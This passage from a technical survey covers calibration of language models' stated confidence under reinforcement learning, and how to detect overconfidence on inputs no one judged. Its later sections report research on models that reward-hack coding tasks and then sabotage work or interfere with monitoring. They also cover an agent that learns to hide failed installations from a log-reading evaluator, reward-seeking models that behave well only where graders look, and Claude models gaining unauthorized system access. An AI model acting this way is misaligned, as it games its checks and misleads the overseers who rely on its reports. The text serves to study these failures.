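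Argon's 4% also doesn't prove that it recognizes its own ignorance well, because a model that abstained too readily would get the same rate. To find out, someone would have to make Argon answer the questions it declined and count how many it got right, as the SimpleQA experiment did for GPT-5-mini. The rates also come from different questions for each model. Claude failed on about 35% of the test and Argon on 52%, and the questions that only Argon failed may have been easier to recognize as unfamiliar.

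A model that abstains appropriately on questions about obscure facts might still answer a question with a missing detail. In AbstentionBench, models that abstained almost perfectly on questions about unknowable things almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

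## Stated confidence outside the subjects a model was trained on

A stated confidence such as "70% sure" gives the user more information than abstention, which only separates the questions a model answers from those it doesn't. The user can compare the figure with the risk they are willing to take. Ordinary RLVR does nothing to make such figures accurate, because the checking program scores only the answer, not the stated confidence, even on the training questions.

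### Better calibrated on one task, worse on six

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two of the paragraphs supplied. They then asked the model for its confidence on HotpotQA and on six other datasets of trivia, science, common sense and mathematics:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Implied average confidence |
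|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before RLVR | 39.7% | 0.53 | 93% |
| HotpotQA, after RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Six other datasets, before | 53.3% | 0.40 | 93% |
| Six other datasets, after | 53.9% | 0.46 | 100% |

The last column is the sum of the other two, which equals the average confidence if a model is overconfident throughout. Confidence rose by about 7 points everywhere. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by 23 points, but grew elsewhere because accuracy hardly changed.

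The improvement on HotpotQA therefore did not come from better confidence figures. After RLVR the model gave almost all its answers near-certain confidence, and its AUROC was 0.50 on HotpotQA and the other datasets, no better than chance. Such a model looks well calibrated wherever it is accurate. Its calibration error was only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% of the questions right, but 0.88 on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right.

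Part of the rise on the other datasets may come from how the researchers asked for the models' confidence. The original model stated its confidence along with its answer, whereas the researchers had the RLVR model complete an unfinished sentence about its confidence. When they told the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainties first, its error on the six datasets was 0.39, about the same as the original model's. They did not try that instruction on the original model, so the effect of training alone is unclear.

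Other groups have found the same contrast. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.32 on mathematics but rose from 0.34 to 0.48 on six other datasets, where its accuracy also fell by 4 points. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that the same model's calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.32 on mathematics and rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on eight other datasets.

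There are exceptions in both directions. When Damani and colleagues repeated their experiment with OLMo-2-7B, the error on the other datasets stayed at 0.48. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) found that RLVR on mathematics raised a 30-billion-parameter model's error on mathematics from 0.14 to 0.16. Its accuracy rose by 8 points, but its confidence rose by about 11. Whether RLVR improves calibration on a subject depends on whether accuracy or confidence rises more on that subject.

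### Why rewarding correctness raises confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics. On problems from AIME 2024, a high-school competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98% and varied less between answers. This confidence appears to be the probability the model assigned to its own responses, not a figure it stated.

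That probability rises because the reward measures how often the model is correct. If a model gives the right answer to a training problem in 70% of its attempts, its average reward is 0.7. Training keeps raising that share until it reaches 100%, since nothing in the reward favors stopping earlier. Ma and colleagues argue that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows only that such a policy is one of the best, since a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same reward.

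The sharpening can carry over to new problems. A small change in a question usually changes the model's probabilities only slightly, but it can change which answer is right. The model may then give nearly all its probability to an answer that is no longer correct.

Stated confidence also rose, although less. Across five collections of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4% and the calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.44 to 0.37, which implies that average stated confidence rose from about 90% to 95%. Here too, stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones despite the lower calibration error, with its AUROC falling from 0.61 to 0.53.

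### A reward for accurate figures

Damani and colleagues' remedy is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − (1 if right, 0 if wrong))²

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

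p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. On average, the model earns 0.40 if it states 100%, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.49, the maximum, if it states 70%.

The penalty also gives the model no reason to choose an answer that is less likely to be right. Under the formula, a model that states the true chance p that its answer is right earns p² on average. This increases with p, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most.

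With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the stated confidence matches the probability p that the answer is correct, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is zero both when p is 0 and when p is 1. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

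Adding a reward for correctness prevents the problem only if the penalty is bounded. *Log loss*, another common way of scoring probabilities, charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Like the Brier score, it is lowest on average when q = p. But there is no limit to how large it can get, and this spoils the incentive to be correct. The expected rewards for a model that always states the true chance are:

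| Chance of being right | With Brier penalty | With log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With log loss, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 point to 5 would lower that threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward would remove it. In general, let S(q, right) and S(q, wrong) be the penalties for stating confidence q when the answer is right or wrong. To remove the incentive to answer wrongly, the reward for a right answer must be at least S(p, right) − S(p, wrong) for every p. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For log loss, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0.

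The researchers demonstrated this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Trained with log loss, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time and never predicted correctly. Trained with the Brier penalty, it was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, accuracy with log loss was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, so the flaw in the incentive does not always cause this failure in practice.

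### How well RLCR worked

RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA, its training task, to 0.03, with accuracy within a point of ordinary RLVR's. On the six other datasets, the error was 0.21, less than half of RLVR's 0.46 but seven times as large as on HotpotQA. The AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets. The model's confidence therefore ranked its answers about as well on new subjects, but the figures it stated were further from its actual accuracy.

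Most of the benefit came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere, still far below RLVR's.

One SimpleQA question asks who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLVR model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but it noted that the person was not well known in the field and stated 25% confidence.

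The average error of 0.21 combines overconfidence on some datasets with underconfidence on others. On SimpleQA the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and its error was 0.34, which implies an average confidence of about 46%. On CommonsenseQA it was right 91% of the time with an error of 0.30, but there it was underconfident, at about 61%. Accuracy differed by 79 points between these two datasets, while confidence differed by only about 15. The model had learned to stop giving 100% as its confidence, but it adjusted its confidence far too little to the difficulty of the subject.

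RLCR can also lower accuracy in some setups. In Ma and colleagues' tests, an RLCR model solved 32.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 40.0% for an RLVR model that also stated its confidence. This is consistent with the derivation above, which describes the best possible policy and not how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues show that while a model is overconfident, a training step that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise its confidence, so the two goals conflict. Their own method separates them by applying the correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens of the stated confidence. Over five collections, a model trained this way was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, with a similar calibration error.

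### From mathematics to obscure facts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, ran a harder test of transfer by training Qwen3-4B only on mathematics and then asking it about obscure facts.

The researchers derived the RLCR reward in a different way. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence q is at least some threshold t. An accepted answer scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and an answer below the threshold counts as an abstention, which scores 2t − 1. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a right answer scores 2q − q² on average and a wrong one scores −q², exactly as in RLCR. The reward therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once. The researchers had first tried stating a threshold in each training prompt, but the model's abstention rate barely changed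 with it.

Wu and colleagues' model answered about 6% of SimpleQA questions correctly both before and after training, but its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. They conclude that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge.

Finlay and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and tested them on SimpleQA, which they treat as a more extreme shift than their other tests. They caution that, with accuracy around 5%, the calibration figures rest on relatively few right answers. The results from the different groups are similar when set side by side. All the models in the last two columns had the RLCR reward:

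| Training | Right after RLCR | Error before | Error after RLVR | Error after RLCR | AUROC after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA, 7B | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics, 7B | 12% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics, 4B | 6% | 0.82 | not reported | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Finlay and colleagues, mathematics, 7B | 5% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
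| Finlay and colleagues, mathematics, 30B | 5% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Wu and colleagues used a smoothed ECE, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the others. In every row, RLCR removed a large part of the error, but the model's stated confidence still averaged roughly 45–65% for answers that were right 5–12% of the time.

However, a lower error is weak evidence that a model recognizes what it does not know. If a model that is right 6% of the time said "50%" to every question, its error would be 0.44, slightly better than that of Wu and colleagues' model. The AUROC is more informative, because it would be 0.50 for any model that always stated the same confidence. Wu and colleagues' model clearly improved on this measure, while the 7-billion-parameter model that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics only went from 0.50 to 0.52. The training seems to carry over to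 a new subject partly as a general lowering of confidence and partly, in some models, as an ability to tell better answers from worse ones.

Averages can mislead here as well. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues' model had about the same calibration error as Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.45). Gemini stated close to 100% confidence throughout and was right on 55% of the questions, with an AUROC of only 0.56. The smaller model's answers were much less accurate, but its stated confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

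### Differences in method

The first two rows of the table use the same starting model and reward, so the training data probably explain much of the difference between 0.34 and 0.54. HotpotQA, like SimpleQA, consists of factual questions. The researchers also removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third. The model therefore got feedback on many questions it had little chance of answering, and learned when to state low confidence. The two runs also used different prompts and training settings, which may account for some of the difference.

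Finlay and colleagues changed when the model states its confidence. Their method, CALIBER, has the model give one figure before it reasons and another after it answers. Training compares the first figure with the share of the model's attempts at that question that were correct, and the second with whether this particular answer was correct. The first figure can reflect only how hard the question looks, while the second can also reflect the model's reasoning and answer.

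With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model's error on SimpleQA, measured with the second figure, was 0.30, compared with 0.55 under RLCR. When the researchers swapped the two training targets, the error was 0.53, so asking twice did little by itself. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.67, which suggests that CALIBER mainly corrected the overall level of the figures. The error fell much less in the 30-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.40.

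Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, has the model give a second figure, for its confidence in its reasoning. Training penalizes the squared gap between the two figures when the answer is right, and the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the error on the six other datasets to 0.17, from 0.22 with RLCR.

These penalties change which stated confidence gets the highest expected reward. If both have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, that confidence is 40%. Models are usually overconfident on new subjects, so a reward that favors slightly low confidence can reduce the error in their stated confidence there, even if they are no better at recognizing their mistakes. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose only from 0.66 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B and did not change for Qwen2.5-7B.

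### Figures that bunch together

The starting model matters too, because reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures that the model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* examined Qwen3-8B and two other models before any confidence training. All three almost always stated one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of their responses had a confidence below 50%.

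RLCR did not undo this. As Qwen3-8B trained, its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise and it continued to use only a few confidence values. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a difficult set of mathematics problems, than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Confidence showed the same weak response to difficulty between SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, but here both test sets were in the subject the model had trained on.

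As with the models that had stopped answering, training pushes a model toward a response more weakly as the response becomes rarer. Suppose a model chooses between stating 95% and 20% confidence on a kind of question it gets right 20% of the time. If it states 20% only once in a hundred answers, the push toward that figure is about 25 times weaker than if it stated each figure half the time, and if it never states 20%, there is no push toward it.

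Damani and colleagues reported a wider spread, with their RLCR model often stating confidence between 40% and 80% on HotpotQA. They trained it from a version of Qwen2.5-7B with no chat training, on questions that varied greatly in how much information they supplied. With the same data and reward, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.03 when they started from Qwen2.5-7B, 0.09 from OLMo-2-7B and 0.23 from Qwen3-8B. This fits the idea that some models start with confidence figures that are harder to change, although the three models also differ in many other ways.

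To widen the range of confidence levels the model states, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* adds supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and that response's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question the model solves 30% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 65% and a wrong one 15%. The training set includes equal numbers of responses for each target. The model learns to state the target for every response but learns the reasoning only from the right ones.

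Adding this supervised fine-tuning stage before RLCR reduced Qwen3-8B's error on eight datasets outside mathematics from 0.31 to 0.18 and raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71. Supervised fine-tuning alone reduced the original model's error on these datasets from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, because the model learned to state lower confidence without learning which answers on a new subject warranted it.

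## Agents judged only in chat, or only on what a log shows

A rater can read all of a chatbot's answer, but people rarely watch every step when the same language models work as agents that write and run code. Some of an agent's behavior may get no feedback, either because safety training consists only of conversations or because evaluators judge the agent's work from a log that leaves things out.

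### Safety training that covers only chat

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the first gap in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught language models ways to cheat on coding tasks, through the prompt or through invented documents added to the training text. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on tasks Anthropic uses to train its own models, where cheating could earn the same reward as a real solution. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because broad misbehavior emerges from narrow training.

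The researchers then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards the models behaved well in chat-like tests but stayed misaligned in agent tasks until the researchers added agent scenarios to the training. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov list varied safety training as one of three remedies that worked in this study, along with preventing the cheating and changing the training prompts.

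Chat-only training is ambiguous in the same way as the CoinRun levels, because "behave well" and "behave well in conversations" earn the same reward on every chat prompt. The models had also earned rewards for cheating as agents, and the chat training didn't penalize that cheating.

The unfounded confidence here is mainly the developers', since the models did not claim to be safe. A developer who concludes from good chat results that a model is safe has extrapolated from judged inputs to unjudged ones. If 80% of a model's use is chat and 20% is agent work, and tests find misbehavior in 1% of chats, then by the worst-case bound the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%.

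### Attempts to reproduce the misalignment

Other researchers can't inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the first part of the experiment with two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They trained the models on programming problems that allowed three kinds of cheating. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In another, the model had learned about the cheats from roughly 70,000 invented documents. A third version accidentally combined the two.

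Most models learned to cheat, although neither GPT-OSS model did so from the documents alone. The table shows how often some of the most misaligned models misbehaved in each test. The first two tests ask questions, and the next two put the model in a scenario where it could interfere with monitoring or frame a colleague:

| Model and source of its knowledge | General questions | Alignment questions | Monitoring scenario | Colleague scenario | Average of six tests |
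|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B, both | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3% | 71% | 14.8% |

The four tests account for the whole average in every row, so the models almost never misbehaved in the other two. A developer who had only asked the first Olmo model questions would have seen it misbehave at most 5.5% of the time and could not have predicted the 65%. Even the scenarios don't predict each other well, since the GPT-OSS model did worst in the one where the Olmo models did fairly well.

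Golechha and colleagues did not add safety training afterwards, so their results are evidence about whether cheating leads to wider misbehavior, but not about whether chat-only training would hide it. The link to cheating is also uncertain in some of their results. For two of the four models, the documents alone raised the misbehavior rate before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. A copy of Olmo 7B trained on tasks that didn't allow cheating also drifted slightly toward misbehavior. GPT-OSS 120B misbehaved less after learning to cheat in the combined version.

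Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 without the documents or the hints, using a more varied set of coding tasks, and let the models discover the cheats themselves. Both did, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. The trained models also cheated more often than the originals on new tasks, especially programming tasks. But they scored about 0 on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring scenario, both before and after training.

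The researchers even tried to provoke wider misbehavior. Partway through training, they added a prompt calling cheating completely unacceptable, hoping that a model that kept cheating would learn to disregard good conduct in general. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, but results on the tests of wider misbehavior almost didn't change.

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition to cheat. In new environments, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, even when a better one was available. The documents used in the other studies may have taught models to treat cheating as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. The choice of models is a less likely explanation, because both Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code.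 The researchers also concede that their training may have been too short or too narrow.

A model trained on a coding task that allows cheating can earn full marks by learning "use these tricks", "get the reward by any means" or "be a bad character". The three studies suggest that which of these it learns depends on details such as what text about cheating it has been given, so a developer can't count on it learning the harmless one.

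### When the evaluator sees only a log

Developers could respond by judging the agent tasks too, but an evaluator can judge only what it sees of the agent's work. A model may cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues found that Olmo models did this more often when training more heavily penalized drift from the starting model, though they compared only a few runs.

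*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF when the agent knows everything that happened and the evaluator sees only a partial log. Each course of events has a true value, which is the total reward the evaluator would assign after seeing everything. Its apparent value is the average true value of all the courses of events that could have produced the same log, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If the same events always produce the same log, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favors the policy with the highest average apparent value.

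The gap between the two values can go in either direction:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation error = max(0, true value − apparent value)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure, in both cases by comparison with the policy that has the highest true value:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value. It looks better than the best policy partly because the evaluator thinks too well of it.
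- *Overjustification* means that a policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value. It pays too much to avoid looking bad, like a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that if RLHF favors a policy that is not truly the best, and does not favor the best one, the favored policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof also covers direct preference optimization.

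### Installing software with the errors hidden

In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The drivers always install correctly and are worth 1 point. CUDA is worth another 10 if it installs and −5 if it fails. The agent can also run the installation with error messages turned off, and a failure hidden this way is worth −6 because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

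If the log reports the drivers and nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. Call the evaluator's suspicion of a hidden failure s. The apparent value of this log is

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−5) = 1 − 6s

Suppose CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and s is also 50%. The silent log then has an apparent value of −2, while a log showing the failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises its apparent value by 2 points but lowers its true value by 1, to −5. With the errors hidden, the installation has an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 and a true value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.

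The table compares this case with one in which the installation has only a 10% chance of success and the evaluator is 90% suspicious of a silent log:

| Policy | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, errors shown | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
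| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, an example of deceptive inflation, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, and the evaluator overestimates the result by 1.5 points on average. In the second, an example of overjustification, the agent should not try to install CUDA. But if it doesn't try, the log shows nothing about CUDA, and the evaluator now assumes the agent is probably hiding a failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation where the evaluator can see it, even though it is almost certain to fail.

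A more suspicious evaluator gets the best policy in the first case, but no level of suspicion does so in the second. Hiding errors looks better than showing them when 1 − 6s is greater than −4, or when s is below 5/6 (about 83%). If the extra penalty for concealment is r points instead of 1, the threshold is 5/(5 + r). In the second case, hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success leaves a much better one. The agent hides its errors when s is below 83% and makes the pointless attempt when s is above 83%.

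Collecting more comparisons would not change this, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited number. Testing the reward model on new logs would not reveal the problem either, because it could predict the evaluator's preferences perfectly even though those preferences rest on a mistaken belief about what happened.

An evaluator's trust also causes problems. In a second example, the agent can install NumPy, a Python library, and the log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. An evaluator who is 90% sure that no output means success gives nearly full credit for it, so the agent learns to skip the installation. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent learns to print a long confirmation that the evaluator would rather not read.

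Lang and colleagues also tried building the evaluator's beliefs into the reward model's training. In simulations, this produced the best policy in three of four cases, but the agent in the first CUDA case still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the comparisons determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward model can therefore assign far too high a value to success with errors hidden and still predict every comparison correctly. Similarly, the epidemic model's data determined only the difference between two unknowns.

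The simulated evaluators follow a simple formula and know exactly what each log could mean, which no real evaluator does. Their beliefs also stay fixed as the agent changes. If an evaluator always knew the agent's current policy and reasoned perfectly about it, the apparent and true values would agree on average. Real evaluators might become more suspicious after discovering a hidden failure, but to discover one they need information from outside the log. Lang and colleagues mention combining many quick judgments based on logs with a few slower ones based on everything the agent did as one option.

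### Which traits spread beyond training

Developers will never judge every situation an agent meets, so they need to know which traits carry over from the situations they do judge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

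*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes *reward-seeking* from cheating. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. It may decline to cheat on a coding task because it predicts that the grader would notice. On judged inputs, it can behave exactly like a model whose goal is to do the task properly. The two may differ only where the reward-seeking model predicts that there is no grader.

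An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows why task variety could matter. It assumes that a model can earn reward either through skills specific to each task or by reasoning about the grader (reward-seeking), and that practice on one task partly carries over to others. In the extreme case, task-specific skills don't carry over at all and reward-seeking carries over completely. Then, if 1,000 practice attempts cover 10 tasks equally, each specific skill gets 100 attempts. If they cover 100 tasks, each skill gets only 10, but reward-seeking still gets 1,000. In the toy model's simulations, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it was rare at the start. This result depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and carrying over at least as well as the specific skills.

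Adding agent scenarios to chat-only training only partly solves the problem. The rule "behave well in conversations" no longer fits all of the training, but "do whatever the grader rewards" fits it as well as the intended rule does.

Evidence that real models become reward-seekers is mixed. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce this with Olmo 3 that found no such effect.

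Good traits can spread too. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models' behavior more broadly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in subjects outside its training and became harder to make misbehave with prompts that assign it a bad character. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

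## How unfounded confidence can be detected

A developer who doubts a model's confidence on unjudged inputs can pay for new judgments or look for warning signs that need no judge, such as answers that change from one attempt to the next. New judgments are stronger evidence but cost more. The developer can check whether the warning signs are reliable only on judged inputs, and then has to trust that they also work on the others.

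| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit: judge a random sample of real cases | A judge who can tell right from wrong | Very rare errors, and cases missing from the records |
| Withheld-slice test: hide some feedback, train, then check | Feedback on a group that resembles the unjudged inputs | Unjudged inputs that differ from that group |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | Several trained models | Errors that all the models share |
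| Agreement between repeated answers | Several answers to each question | Errors that the model repeats |
| Probe of internal states | Access to the model's internals and some judged answers | Subjects unlike those the probe learned from |
| Conformal threshold | Usually a few hundred judged cases | New cases unlike the judged ones |

### Random audits

In a random audit, a judge checks whether a model was right on cases drawn at random from its real use. If the model errs at a rate p, the chance that it got all n audited cases right is (1 − p)^n. For an error rate of 5% and 59 cases, that is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so the audit has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

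If the error rate were 1%, an auditor would find no errors in 300 cases only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). An auditor who finds none can therefore put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A single error in the 300 cases would raise that limit to about 1.6%. By the rule of three, the limit after n cases without an error is about 3/n. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to their own results in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, noting that zero failures in 500 trials still allows a true failure rate of up to 0.6%.

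None of this requires any assumption about the model. Manski accepts that judged cases can represent the rest when they are chosen at random, and an audit deliberately chooses them that way.

Audits can test confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose an auditor draws 100 answers that a model gave with 90% confidence. If the model is calibrated, about 10 will be wrong, and rarely more than 16. If 25 are wrong, the model is overconfident.

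An audit that samples from all uses can overlook a small group of inputs. Suppose 2% of users' questions concern a subject that training never covered, and the model gets half of those wrong. A sample of 300 will contain about six such questions and three errors, which looks like an acceptable 1% error rate. Sixty questions on that subject would expose the problem, but the auditor has to know which subject to test.

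Random sampling usually misses very rare errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then ran an automated filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

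A search was the right tool because 300 random draws from the 481 million transcripts would have had only about one chance in 4,000 of hitting any of the incidents, even if each had filled 100 transcripts. But a search puts no upper limit on how many bad transcripts it missed. Auditing a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would provide a loose limit. If 300 sampled transcripts were all clean, there could still be as many as 4.7 million bad ones. An audit also covers only the records it draws from, so a random audit of the original list would have missed the fourth incident too if it was never on that list.

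Audits can also cause harm. Monedo's random loans were an audit of this kind, and 66% of them went bad. A court that wanted to audit predictions about jailed defendants would have to release some of them at random.

### When no judge can tell right from wrong

Sometimes an evaluator could judge an output if given more information. A log may not show whether an agent hid a failed installation, but an evaluator could tell from a full recording of the agent's actions. Reviewing full recordings is slow, but an audit needs only a few hundred. For a forecast, the developer can store the model's confidence now and judge the answer once the outcome is known.

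Contradictions between a model's answers can reveal some of its errors, because at least one of two incompatible answers to a question must be wrong. If a model answers every question twice and contradicts itself on 20% of them, at least 10% of its answers are wrong. The true figure may be much higher, because a model that repeats the same mistake doesn't contradict itself.

Auditors should count answers they can't judge as unknown rather than drop them. Suppose that of 300 audited answers, 270 are right, 6 are wrong and 24 can't be judged. The error rate in the sample is then between 2% and 10%, depending on how many of the 24 are wrong. Dropping the 24 would give 2.2%, but they may well be wrong more often than the others, since answers that are hard to check are often answers to hard questions.

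Contraction can rank a model against human judges without filling in any missing outcome, and sometimes that comparison is enough. But if the range is too wide to support a decision, more analysis of the same records won't narrow it. The developer can then restrict the model to questions that somebody can check, or at least stop presenting its confidence on other questions as a probability.

### Withheld-slice tests

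A developer can also create an artificial gap in the feedback and see what the model does there. The procedure is:

1. Choose a group (or "slice") of judged inputs that resembles the unjudged ones. A lender worried about refused applicants might choose the approved applicants with the lowest credit scores. A random tenth of all approved applicants would not do, because they are just like the applicants left in the training data.
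2. Remove the feedback on that slice, along with any near-copies elsewhere in the data, and train the model.
3. Record the model's confidence on the slice, then bring back the hidden feedback and compare confidence with accuracy.
4. Train a second model with the feedback left in. If it is just as overconfident on the slice, the missing feedback was not the cause.

Li and Hoiem's test on unfamiliar ages followed the first three steps. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, did something similar with whole subjects. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems and then tested several measures of its confidence on five sets of mathematics problems and five sets of factual questions. Accuracy was between 54% and 64% on mathematics, depending on the training method, and 31% on the factual questions:

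| Source of the confidence figure | ECE, mathematics | ECE, facts | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
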